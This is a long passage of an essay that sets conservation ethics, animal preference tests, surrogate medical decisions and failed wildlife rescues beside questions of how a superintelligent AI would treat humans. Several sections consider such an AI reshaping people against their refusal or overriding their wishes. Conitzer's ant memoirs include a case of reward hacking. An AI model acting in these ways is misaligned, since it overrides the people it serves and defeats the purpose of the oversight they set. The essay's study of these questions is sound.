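Some conservationists reject this kind of killing altogether. Their movement, compassionate conservation, has the motto "first, do no harm" and holds that individual animals matter whether their species is rare or common, native or introduced. Wallach, Batavia and colleagues (2020) argue in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* that every sentient animal is a person in the moral sense, someone we owe respect and may not use merely as a means.

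Wallach and colleagues reconstruct the usual defence of killing animals for conservation as an argument with four premises. These are that (1) conservation aims to protect biodiversity, (2) protecting biodiversity means protecting native species, (3) whatever we must do to nonhuman animals to achieve that aim is acceptable, and (4) harming such animals is sometimes necessary to protect native species. Wallach and colleagues accept the first premise but dispute the other three.

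Wallach and colleagues' best example concerns the word "nonhuman". People have destroyed more habitat than any introduced cat or rat, yet nobody proposes to shoot people to protect wildlife. Wallach and colleagues observe that no one would call killing people to control their population compassionate, whatever the reasons, methods or results. If conservationists call the same treatment of animals compassionate, they must be using the word in a weaker sense. A critic can reply that humans have a higher moral status than owls, as most people believe. But that reply defends the killing by appealing to the animals' lower status rather than to compassion for them.

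Wallach and colleagues also doubt that killing works as well as its defenders think. On Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, managers killed the cats, and rabbits then multiplied and stripped much of the vegetation. That case supports better planning more than a ban on killing, since the vegetation began to recover after managers killed the rabbits too.

Critics answer that leaving animals alone can also be cruel. Johnson, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences Matter*, give the example of Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where mice that people introduced kill nearly two million seabird chicks a year. The mice eat the chicks alive, and observers believe that many suffer severely. Some of the seabird species live almost nowhere else. Without intervention, chicks will keep dying this way every year, whereas a successful poisoning would need to kill the mice only once.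 An attempt in 2021 failed because some mice survived, so the benefit is not guaranteed, but the harm of inaction is well documented.

Johnson and colleagues also reject the charge that conservationists treat animals merely as a means. They borrow Derek Parfit's comparison of two scientists who do the same experimental research on animals. One ignores the animals' suffering, while the other tries to keep it to a minimum. Only the first treats the animals merely as a means. By this standard, Nuremberg's keepers did not treat the baboons merely as a means, because they took trouble to prevent fear and pain. Most people would want a stricter standard for themselves, since using a good anaesthetic would not excuse a surgeon who killed a healthy patient for his organs.

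Wallach and colleagues also dispute the preference for native species, which they think judges animals by their history with humans instead of by their own interests. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper by Australian scientists, calls it "absurd and neocolonialist" to deny that the preference has any ethical basis. Australia's native animals evolved in isolation for millions of years, and many First Nations peoples consider themselves obliged to care for them. Those are serious reasons to value the native species, but they don't make being killed any better for an individual fox.

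*Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice* (Bobier and Allen, 2022) argues that compassionate and traditional conservationists should end up permitting many of the same things. Even Tom Regan, the philosopher best known for defending animal rights, held that when everyone faces an equal harm, we should override the rights of the few to protect the many. His example was 51 trapped miners, 50 of whom could be saved by killing one. Bobier and Allen apply this reasoning to an island where about 300 feral goats were destroying the vegetation. The goats would eventually have starved along with the other animals, so releasing two dingoes to kill them could be defended on Regan's principles.

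This shows that a defender of animal rights could accept some culls, but the two camps still disagree about important cases. When animals are about to starve, killing them quickly may be the kindest option for them. Johnson and colleagues report that thousands of feral horses starved in Australia after people failed to cull them. Marius was not about to starve, and most barred owls aren't either. Killing such animals can be justified only by a benefit to others, and in the owls' case Regan's principle seems to count against it, because the owls being shot outnumber those being helped.

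"Do no harm" is also hard to apply when every option harms someone. *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* supports many of the movement's aims but warns that a well-meant decision not to act could have dire consequences for animals. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy answer when the choice is between harming individuals and losing a species. They say only that someone who regarded animals as persons could not adopt a goal that depended on mass killing.

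### From preserving to editing

A stronger party that values a species may also want to change it. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people with advanced technology could alter parasitic insects that eat their hosts alive, rather than wipe them out. People could give screwworm larvae an anaesthetic to inject, or make the flies lay their eggs in plants. An AI that was fond of humanity might likewise create a new breed of humans without music or without loneliness.

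The argument has five premises, most of which Yudkowsky and Soares leave implicit:

1. The AI wants humanity to continue.
2. It also has other values, some of which concern what people are like.
3. Some human traits conflict with those values.
4. It can change these traits without, in its own view, ending humanity.
5. It does not treat people's refusal as decisive.

If all five are true, the AI will probably keep an altered humanity.

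Yudkowsky and Soares grant the first premise only for the sake of argument, since they expect an AI's desires to be too strange to include people. The second premise doesn't depend on those desires being strange, because any agent that values more than one thing may have values that conflict.

The third premise requires strange values for some traits but not for others. An AI would need very alien tastes to object to music. But loneliness hurts, and a kind AI could want to remove it for the same reason that a kind person would want to spare an animal from being eaten alive. It might also want to remove grief, jealousy or the fear of death. So the argument does not require the AI to be indifferent to people or to have strange values. Strange values would make the changes harder to predict and probably worse, but a kind AI could also want to make changes that people would refuse.

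The fourth premise is easier to satisfy when the AI cares about the species. A conservationist might still count a screwworm fly that fed on plants as a screwworm fly. An AI might likewise still count people who never felt lonely as human, which would not reassure someone who wanted to remain as he was.

Human behaviour gives the argument only partial support. In the twentieth century the United States eradicated the screwworm fly from its territory by releasing millions of sterile males, but it did so to protect cattle, and hardly anyone was trying to spare wild deer. Many people who care about animals also think nature should be left as it is. Wallach and colleagues describe pain and death as integral to life and say that conservation does not aim to change basic evolutionary processes. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that we don't know what people would want if they could remove the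 suffering and keep everything else. That is a fair reply, but it leaves their conclusion a possibility and not a prediction, because a stronger party can also value leaving others as they are.

The fifth premise matters most for a kind AI. Flies cannot refuse to be altered, so what people would do to flies is little evidence of whether an AI would listen to someone who said no. But refusal may not protect people not yet born. An AI could leave every living person unchanged and alter only the next generation so that they never felt lonely, and they might be perfectly happy that way. Their approval, like that of the orphan raised as a monk, would be weak evidence that the change was good.

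### Caring about humanity and caring about each person

"Care about humanity" can mean caring that humanity continues or caring about each human being. The two usually require the same actions, but they can require opposite ones.

Suppose the last 400 people on Earth live in a sealed settlement that cannot support anyone else. They are healthy and content, and none of them wants children. An AI that cared only that humanity continued would have to make some of them have children, and it would have a reason to kill the oldest to make room. If it cared about each of them instead, it would let them live out their lives, even though humanity would then end. Nuremberg Zoo faced a milder form of this choice and rejected sterilisation because it wanted the population to continue.

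Preserving humanity could also require very few living people, or none. Another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, describes an AI that preserves human brains in amber, or stores a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. That might satisfy an AI that valued humanity as a part of history, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who cared about the people themselves.

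Caring about individuals is safer for them, but it matters how the AI weighs one person against another. If it only adds up everyone's welfare, it may kill one person whenever the benefit to others outweighs the harm to that person. People don't judge by total welfare alone. Latombe and colleagues report that about 90% of people would divert a runaway tram so that it killed one person instead of five, but most would refuse to push someone in front of it to save the same five. An AI that refused ever to harm anyone would not push the person either, but it might also let an epidemic spread by refusing to quarantine a healthy carrier.

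If developers had to choose between an AI that cared about each person and one that cared only about humanity's survival, the first would be better. It would still have a reason to preserve humanity, because most people want humanity to continue and many have children whose future matters to them. The second would have a reason to protect a particular person only if that person helped humanity survive.

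An AI that cared about individual people might still change them in ways they did not want. It might take away the loneliness of an old man living alone, for his own sake, when he would rather go on missing his wife.

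## How the stronger party finds out what the weaker one wants

An AI would have to know about the old man's wish to go on missing his wife in order to respect it, and he could tell the AI himself. Animals can't say what they want, so researchers have to infer it from how the animals behave.

### Making an animal pay

A mink that chooses a tennis ball over an empty cage prefers the ball, but it may hardly notice when someone takes the ball away. To find out how much an animal wants something, researchers make the animal work for it and then increase the work required.

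Researchers put a resource behind a door that the animal has to push open, and they count its visits. They add weight to the door over days or weeks, counting visits at each weight, and repeat this for every resource they want to compare. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough borrow several measures from economics to interpret the results. The reservation price is the heaviest door the animal will push. Elasticity is how sharply its visits fall as the door gets heavier, so an animal that keeps coming back regardless has inelastic demand. Consumer surplus is the area under the curve relating visits to door weight, and it estimates how much the animal gains from having access. The method assumes that pleasure drives an animal's choices, as it often drives ours.

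*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), by the same three researchers, used these measures to settle an argument about fur farms. Farmers took their minks' good health and successful breeding as evidence that the animals had adapted to cages. Campaigners replied that a wild mink patrols a territory one to four kilometres long and dives for prey, so a cage less than a metre long must frustrate it.

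Mason and colleagues gave each of 16 farm-raised mink, eight of each sex, an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One compartment led to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Others held a second nest, a raised platform, a plastic tunnel, toys, or a changing supply of unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how hard the mink would push for extra space alone. The doors had no added weight in the first week, and the researchers then added 250 grams each week, up to 1.25 kilograms.

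The pool came first on every measure. The mink put the most effort into reaching it, pushed the heaviest doors to get there, and cut their visits least as the doors got heavier each week.

Next, the researchers blocked 14 of the mink from one thing at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, a difference that was not statistically significant. It did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. The mink still wanted to swim even though farmers had bred their ancestors in captivity for more than 70 generations.

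The experiment is strong evidence that mink value a pool once they have one, but weaker evidence that they suffer if they have never had one. Cortisol also rises with exertion, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool were generally those that had become most active. Every mink in the test had also had weeks to get used to swimming before the researchers shut the door. Vinke (2008) reviewed the research on farmed mink and concluded that swimming is probably not an innate need, but that mink that have tried water become motivated to use it. Some mink never use a pool. If Vinke is right, giving a mink a pool partly creates the want that the pool then meets, which is a milder version of the problem with Parfit's drug.

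These tests work only for things an animal can try and then return to. When a kestrel caught for a breeding programme struggles in the net, conservationists can tell that it dislikes being held. But they can't learn from its struggling, or from a test with a weighted door, whether it would accept a bad week in exchange for ten more years of life, since a kestrel presumably has no idea of ten years.

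### Guessing what a patient would choose

People can say what they want, even in advance. When a patient is in a coma and has not done so, a relative often has to decide. In many countries the relative must use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that this combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that the relative ought to decide the same way.

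Relatives are only moderately good at predicting what a patient would want. Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, so they test people who can still answer, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They might ask a woman to imagine that a stroke has left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. She says whether she would want doctors to try to restart her heart if it stopped, and her husband separately predicts her answer.

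*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) pooled 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 predictions, and found that the predictions were right 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment the patient needed to stay alive, so acting on many of the wrong predictions would have meant letting someone die who wanted to live, or keeping someone alive who would have refused treatment. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

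Even these figures may overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes. When nearly all patients want the same thing, a relative can score well just by assuming that this patient is like the others. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% of the predictions were right. But the relatives rarely recognized the patients whose wishes were unusual. They correctly predicted the choices of only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug and two of the 19 who would have chosen a procedure to remove the clot.

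Shalowitz and colleagues found that people did not predict a patient's wishes more accurately when they had discussed them beforehand, or when the patient had chosen them to make the decisions. A few individual studies do report that discussion helps. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that people who have discussed a patient's wishes are less likely to say they don't know them, but not clearly more likely to get them right.

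Some of the errors come from relatives who care about the patient but focus more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In an American study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019), 78% of the people deciding for a patient did this. Others try to follow the patient's wishes but are influenced by their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found this among older couples, and suggested that a husband may know roughly what his wife wants and still predict badly because he is more or less willing than she is to take risks.

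### Whether AI predicts better

An AI need not share a husband's attitude to risk, and it could learn from far more patients than any family knows. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical "patient preference predictor" in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). They suggested surveying many people about their circumstances, values and the treatment they would want, then using the answers to predict what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would want.

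*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first version built with machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model was correct about 70.6% of the time. It was more accurate than the participants' own partners, but no more accurate than the median for relatives in the dementia review, and it covers only this one decision.

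A predictor of this kind has the same weakness as the relatives in the stroke study, because it assumes that a person wants what similar people want. Some researchers therefore propose a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts and other writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) argues that predicting individual wishes matters because often no treatment is medically best, and the right choice then depends on how the patient would weigh the risks. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the model adds nothing. If the patient's writing contains evidence of what she wanted, her family can read it themselves. If it doesn't, the model's answer will sound like her but be based on what other people want.

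Marchegiani's objection seems too strong for the cases in between, where the evidence is real but scattered over thousands of small choices that no relative would have time to read. However, language models have not always been good at using such evidence. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether they could learn one person's moral preferences from 20 of that person's decisions. The examples helped them little or not at all. The decisions did contain usable information, because a small neural network fitted to the same 20 predicted the person's other choices with 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another.

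Better models will probably close that gap, and a superintelligence might predict people's choices far more accurately than their families do. But part of the error comes from patients changing their minds. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) found that about 30% of patients do so about end-of-life care, in ways that nobody could have predicted. Even a perfect record of what such a patient said last year might not match what she would say now.

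Even when a prediction is accurate, the person making the decision may not act on it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that the person making the decision, not the patient's preferences, should determine how it was made.

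### Imposing one's own preferences

Relatives face grief, family pressure and hospital bills, any of which could explain why they don't simply do what the patient wants. Experiments with small sums of money remove those influences. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels asked 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne to decide which options a stranger would have. One set of options was:

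- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €2 today and €9 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

The participants could offer the stranger all three options, or remove one or two. They could also advise against an option without removing it, and their decisions for the stranger didn't affect their own pay. Even so, 31% removed the €4 option and 15% removed the €2 option. Across all the sets of options, participants removed the least patient choice about a third of the time and the most patient choice about a twentieth. Thirty-eight percent never removed an option.

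In 65% of the cases where participants had removed an option from the stranger's choices, they said the smaller set was better for him. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Generous participants interfered too. Ambuehl and colleagues separately let each participant raise another stranger's pay by a euro at no cost, and the 86% who did so removed the least patient option just as often as the whole group did.

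Participants' views of what was good for a stranger depended heavily on what they wanted for themselves. Among those who removed options, the most patient let the stranger take about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a largest possible difference of €5. Participants also overestimated how similar strangers' choices would be to their own. As a result, both patient participants, who set strict limits, and impatient ones, who set loose limits, thought their limits would affect few people. Someone who believes that most people already agree with her is unlikely to notice how much she is overriding them.

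The participants gave some weight to what the stranger said about himself. They restricted him less when he said he was impatient and happy about it than when he said he often regretted his decisions. This suggests that better information would reduce the problem, and another experiment tested by how much.

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) had people choose between €15 for certain and a lottery worth €16 on average. A second participant could let the chooser decide or impose one of the two options. Fully informing the choosers about the lottery cut interference by more than 60%, so most people respect a choice once they believe the chooser understands it.

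Grossmann then told some of the second participants what an uninformed chooser would have picked if he had known the odds. They were more likely to impose that option, but their own preference affected their decision about as much. They also imposed the safe option more often than the two people's preferences would explain. When both people preferred the safe €15, the second participant imposed it in 80% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, the second participant imposed the lottery in only 52%.

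The sums were small, and the participants were strangers who would never meet. With more at stake, people might try harder to get the answer right, or they might be even more cautious. The daughter choosing between her father's flat and a care home knows she would feel responsible if he fell on the stairs, while nobody would blame her if he were bored in the care home. She could choose the care home even if she knew he would rather take the risk.

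An AI might have less of this tendency than people do, but developers can't assume so, because a model trained to avoid harm could easily acquire the same bias towards safety. Even a model that knew people's wishes very well would follow them only if that knowledge, rather than some preference of its own, determined what it did.

### Humans who serve ants

So far the stronger party has had to predict choices between options that the weaker party understands, but a superintelligence could have options that people can't understand at all. Nobody can give an example of one, since anything a person can describe is something a person can think of. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by making humans the stronger party. He supposes that ants have somehow managed to make humans serve them, and writes a series of imaginary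 memoirs by those humans. They try to do what the ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, rather than what people might think best for ants.

In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants would recognise, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, even when an infection wipes out colony after colony. An AI that did only the tasks people thought to give it would have the same limits.

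The humans in the second memoir are free to act on their own initiative, and they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms, which lets them release the animals beside the ants and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average this arrangement gives them the most satisfaction. AI researchers call this reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score highly on the measure its designers chose while defeating the measure's purpose. Such stories usually involve outcomes that seem obvious afterwards, but in Conitzer's version the ants could not have foreseen the farms and could not understand them even if someone tried to explain.

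One way to prevent anteater farms would be to let the humans give advice but not act. In the fourth memoir they tell the ants where food and predators are, which helps a little, although some ants still can't escape a predator they have heard about. But the humans can't explain infectious disease to an ant, so the colonies die when a fungus arrives. This memoir tests proposals for an AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. Even if such an AI never did harm, its best advice might be useless to people who couldn't follow it.

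Two compromises do better but still fall short. In the fifth memoir, the humans may act on their own scientific knowledge, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the nest, but they aren't allowed to develop a fungicide, and many colonies collapse. In the sixth, they may do anything except change what the ants hold dear. They fill other planets with laboratories that work to protect ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing of the sun. The ants are safe, but they stay on Earth in unchanged anthills forever, because moving them or altering the anthill would violate a concept they hold sacred. Perhaps they would have liked to live on other planets, even if their anthills had to be slightly different.

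Conitzer concedes that some readers may find this last outcome acceptable, and most conservationists would be delighted with it for an endangered species. The ants lose only possibilities they never knew about, so someone who measures welfare by satisfied desires would find it hard to say the ants had lost anything.

### What people would want if they knew more

The usual answer to the problem of ignorance is to act on what the weaker party would want if it knew more. Yudkowsky (2004) developed this idea into a goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose without the mistake.

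For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky's proposal has several parts. The AI would work out what people would want if they:

1. knew more facts
2. thought faster and more clearly
3. were closer to the people they wish they were
4. had spent longer growing and arguing together

It would then act where these improved wishes agreed and leave options open elsewhere. The third part covers desires that people disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder.

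Yudkowsky warns that such reasoning is dangerous when people use it. He says a person should not follow a friend's supposed volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for those people's own good. The studies of relatives and of choosers support both claims. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. He would let an AI go further than a friend because it might predict better and need not have inherited our urge to meddle.

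Yudkowsky also suggested some safeguards. One depends on the "distance" of a predicted wish, meaning how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away because he would agree with it at once. A wish at a long distance would be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky proposed that distant wishes should count for much more when they forbid something than when they demand it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it, but not to make people fill their lives with it now. If the predictions became too uncertain or contradictory, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. He presented all this as unfinished and revised his view of some safeguards within the same essay.

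In the seventh memoir, Conitzer imagines humans trying something similar for ants. Their Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences gave up asking the ants long ago, and now studies their behaviour and argues about how to interpret it. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. The humans are now building the spaceships. Conitzer links this memoir to AI designs in which the system is uncertain about human preferences and learns about them from human behaviour.

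He objects that the Council's question may have no answer. To understand space travel, an ant would have to become a different kind of creature, and the Council could not learn what an ant wants from what that creature wanted. The Council would also have to choose among many ways of turning an ant into something that understands relativity, and its choice would decide the answer. For example, an ant given a curious mind may board the spaceship, while one given a cautious mind may stay at home.

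This objection fails in the diamond case, because Fred is the same person after he looks inside box B. It is also weak in the father's case, since he could visit the care home and remain the same man. It is stronger in the case of a child growing up, because a six-year-old could not understand much of what she will want at thirty, and she will be very different by then. But there will be a real woman of thirty who can say whether her parents chose well, whereas an ant will never become a creature that can discuss spaceships.

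Yudkowsky came close to the same difficulty when he considered infants. He noticed that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's wishes might turn the baby into a kind of super-infant rather than an adult, because the idea that babies should become adults exists in their parents' minds and not in theirs. He proposed extrapolating everyone's wishes together, so that adults' wishes for children would count. That works for babies because there are adults to consult. If a superintelligence had options as far beyond every human as adulthood is beyond a baby, it would have no equivalent of those adults to consult. It would have to decide for itself what humans should become before it could work out what they would want.

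Conitzer suggests that a council in this position might use a simple rule, such as giving the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. But the rule would reflect the council's own view of what is good for ants, even if that view were kind and correct. If there are objective facts about right and wrong, an AI far more intelligent than people may be more likely to discover them, and people might then feel safer leaving decisions to it. But Conitzer adds that the right thing might turn out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard, in which case people who had wanted an AI to do what is right might realize that they wanted something else.

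### Whether an AI would be to people as people are to ants

All of this depends on the gap being very large, and Conitzer does not insist that it will be. He thinks many alignment researchers have a smaller gap in mind, whether or not they realise it.

AI might surpass people in everything but not by much, so a person with enough time and help could still follow its reasoning on any one subject. People could then usefully take part in decisions, and AI wouldn't have to extrapolate very far from their current wishes. Conitzer doubts that AI will stop there, because humans appeared only recently and it would be surprising if they had nearly reached the limit of intelligence. He also notes that people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century, which he takes as a hint that some things may be beyond them.

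He finds it more realistic that AI could be vastly better than people at some things, such as engineering or speed, while understanding the world less well in other ways. Such a system could still kill everyone, by accident or because someone told it to. But the cause would not be that human wishes didn't apply to its options, and the methods that fail to show what ants want might work well enough for it to learn what people want.

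The ant example makes it easy to overlook cases where the weaker party can't understand a method but can understand its result. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still decide about a drug if her doctor tells her that it will probably stop the pain and may make her drowsy. Many of a superintelligence's options might likewise have incomprehensible methods but ordinary results, and people could say whether they wanted those results. Their answers would be worth less if the AI described the results misleadingly, or if the option would change what people cared about.

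Finally, an AI might surpass people in every intellectual respect and still not know what it is like to be human. Conitzer compares it to the scientist in a thought experiment who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Such an AI could predict that an old man would refuse to have his grief removed without understanding what the grief meant to him. It would have to get that understanding, which every human has, from people, either in advance or by continuing to consult them.

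## Rescues that harmed the animals they were meant to save

An AI that consulted people and understood what they wanted could still harm them when it acted. Conservationists have sometimes killed the animals they were trying to save. In some cases they didn't know enough, but in others they went ahead despite knowing about the danger.

### How often moving animals goes wrong

Several of the worst cases happened during capture or translocation (moving animals to a new home). They are famous because they were so bad, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens.

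Griffith, Scott and colleagues surveyed people who had released native birds and mammals in North America, Australia and New Zealand between 1973 and 1986. Releases of game animals succeeded 86% of the time, but those of threatened or otherwise sensitive species succeeded only 46%. In 2000, Fischer and Lindenmayer reviewed the published record and found that, of 116 attempts to return a species to a place it had disappeared from, 26% had succeeded, 27% had failed, and the rest had no clear outcome yet.

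A failed translocation usually means the animals didn't establish a lasting population, not that the move killed them. Few animals die in transit when the staff know the species well. Kenya's wildlife ministry says the country moved 149 rhinos between 2005 and 2017 and lost eight. *A field effort to capture critically endangered vaquitas Phocoena sinus for protection* (Rojas-Bracho, Gulland and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers in European waters caught and tagged almost 200 harbour porpoises over two decades, and only three died.

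Animals also die after release. A 2008 review of carnivore releases found that about half of the wild-caught animals survived, but only about a third of those born in captivity did. Some of the animals that died would have died in the same period anyway. Others died because they had never learned how to live where people put them. *Strategies for integrating animal social learning and culture into conservation translocation practice* (Greggor, de Silva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of young California condors released without adults to learn from. The birds began perching on power poles, which wild condors had not done before.

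A species with thousands of members can survive many such losses, but so few black-footed ferrets and vaquitas remained that a single mistake could kill a large share of them.

### A vaccine that was safe for other ferrets

The black-footed ferret is a small North American predator that lives in prairie dog burrows and eats mostly prairie dogs. Farmers ploughed up the prairie and poisoned the prairie dogs, and by 1971 the only ferrets anyone knew of were in South Dakota. That year the US Fish and Wildlife Service began catching some of them to breed in captivity.

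Canine distemper kills nearly every domestic ferret that catches it, so staff vaccinated six newly arrived black-footed ferrets against it. Four of them died of distemper (Thorne and Williams, 1988, *Disease and Endangered Species*). The vaccine contained live distemper virus that its makers had weakened, and it had already proved safe in domestic ferrets and in Siberian polecats, close relatives of the black-footed ferret. *Fatal vaccine-induced canine distemper virus infection in black-footed ferrets* (Carpenter, Appel and colleagues, 1976) reports that all four died within 21 days and that the virus was not weak enough for this species.

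The breeding programme had only nine ferrets in total. They produced two litters of five, but eight of the ten young were born dead and the other two died within days. The wild population in South Dakota disappeared later in the decade.

The staff had made a reasonable inference from the closest relatives they could test. Vaccinating one ferret first and waiting a month could have limited the deaths, but two of the six survived the vaccine, so the staff might have tested a survivor and wrongly concluded that the vaccine was safe.

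In 1981 people found another colony, near Meeteetse in Wyoming, and its managers were much more careful. They banned dogs from the site and made everyone near a trapped ferret wear a surgical mask. Most of the ferrets caught for research received a killed-virus vaccine, which couldn't give them distemper, but advisers warned that it might not protect them for long. When plague broke out among the prairie dogs in 1985, workers dusted about 80,000 burrows with insecticide to kill the fleas that spread it.

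Distemper reached the colony that year anyway. Biologists had just caught six ferrets in case a catastrophe struck the colony, and two of them were already infected. The breeding centre had taken precautions against disease from outside the colony but not against disease the ferrets brought with them, and all six died. The biologists then caught every ferret they could find. By February 1987 they had 18 in captivity and could find no others in the wild.

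The killed vaccine used to avoid repeating the mistake of the 1970s probably did little for the ferrets. *Canine Distemper Virus in Endangered Species*, a review of the evidence, calls killed distemper vaccines safe but ineffective, and reports that live ones have also killed red pandas, African hunting dogs and European mink. The solution was a vaccine that carries distemper genes inside a different virus. *Recombitek canine distemper vaccine as an alternative for purevax distemper vaccine* (Wright, Livieri and Santymire, 2022) reports that the ferret recovery programme has used it safely.

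### Test results that did not reach the vets

Nobody knew in 1971 that the vaccine would kill black-footed ferrets, but some people in Kenya knew about the danger to the rhinos in 2018.

Tsavo East National Park had about 2,000 black rhinos in the mid-twentieth century, before poachers killed nearly all of them. Kenya's other rhino reserves were running out of space, so the Kenya Wildlife Service (KWS) and the charity WWF prepared a fenced sanctuary in the park. According to Save the Rhino's *All rhinos translocated to Tsavo East National Park have died*, the planners first hoped large pits would collect enough rainwater for the rhinos, but later decided to drill boreholes.

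On 26 June 2018 KWS began moving 14 rhinos to the sanctuary. It halted the operation after moving 11, all of which died. The salty borehole water made them thirstier, so they drank more of it, and the salt drew water out of their tissues. The last survivor was too weak to fend off lions. A Kenya Veterinary Board inquiry blamed the water for the other ten deaths, according to Ouko's *Massive negligence led to death of 10 black rhinos* (2018). A separate inquiry for the wildlife ministry blamed severe stress made worse by salt poisoning, along with dehydration and starvation. The government called the toll "unprecedented" in more than a decade of such moves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8 endangered black rhinos die in Kenya after relocation* (2018).

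KWS scientists had tested the water 15 times between February and May. On some dates its salinity was more than three times the recommended limit for livestock, and the scientists warned in their report of a possible risk to rhinos that had never drunk salty water, according to Nation's *KWS report* (2018). The veterinary board found that nobody had shared the results with KWS's management or its vets. The head of the vets' union, quoted in Blandy's *How a plan to save Kenya's rhino left 11 dead* (2018), said the vets lost time looking for other causes, such as a snake bite, when the first rhino fell ill.

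Senior people had also heard about the problem well before the tests. KWS's board of trustees had declined three times to approve the move, partly because of the salty water, according to a parliamentary inquiry described in Nation's *How black rhinos died as Balala staff chased WWF deal*. The board's term ended in April 2018, and KWS moved the rhinos before the minister had appointed a new board. In a speech published by Mzalendo, a website that tracks Kenya's parliament, a member of the committee behind the inquiry said that one official had withheld the water results and that KWS had put a marine ecologist in charge of habitats on land.

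The parliamentary inquiry also alleged that WWF had pressed for speed because good publicity would help it win €25 million from Germany. WWF rejected this, according to the South China Morning Post's *WWF rejects Kenya’s claim that it played a hand in the death* (2019). WWF's rhino expert told Blandy that KWS had regularly assured the organisation that the site was safe. If the allegation is true, the people pushing the project cared about rhinos but also had another reason to hurry.

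The ministry suspended or demoted several officials, including vets whom the veterinary board later cleared. Save the Rhino worried that Kenya would become afraid to move rhinos at all. It thought this could do as much harm as poaching, because small isolated herds become inbred. KWS eventually resumed large moves, and in early 2024 it took 21 black rhinos to Loisaba, a reserve in northern Kenya, without a similar disaster.

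### The last attempt to save the vaquita

The vaquita, a small porpoise, lives only in the Upper Gulf of California, where it drowns in gillnets, long walls of mesh hung in the water. Mexico created a refuge in 2005, paid fishers to stop using the nets, and banned most gillnet fishing in 2015. But criminals in China and Hong Kong were paying up to $20,000 a kilogram for the swim bladder of the totoaba, a large fish, so poachers kept setting nets to catch totoabas. The number of vaquitas fell from an estimated 567 in 1997 to 30 in 2016.

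Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, who ran the operation to catch the survivors, describe how the plan changed as the population shrank. In 2014 the government's scientific advisers rejected capture as too risky. The next year specialists drew up a cautious plan in which each step would begin only if the previous one had worked. In late 2016 the government asked them to compress the steps into a single operation. By 2017 the advisers thought capture was "the only hope for the survival of the species in the short term".

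The team did not know whether vaquitas could survive capture, live in a pen, breed there or return to the sea. They adapted a method that researchers had used to net 37 harbour porpoises without any deaths. Ninety experts from nine countries took part, and the operation cost about $5 million.

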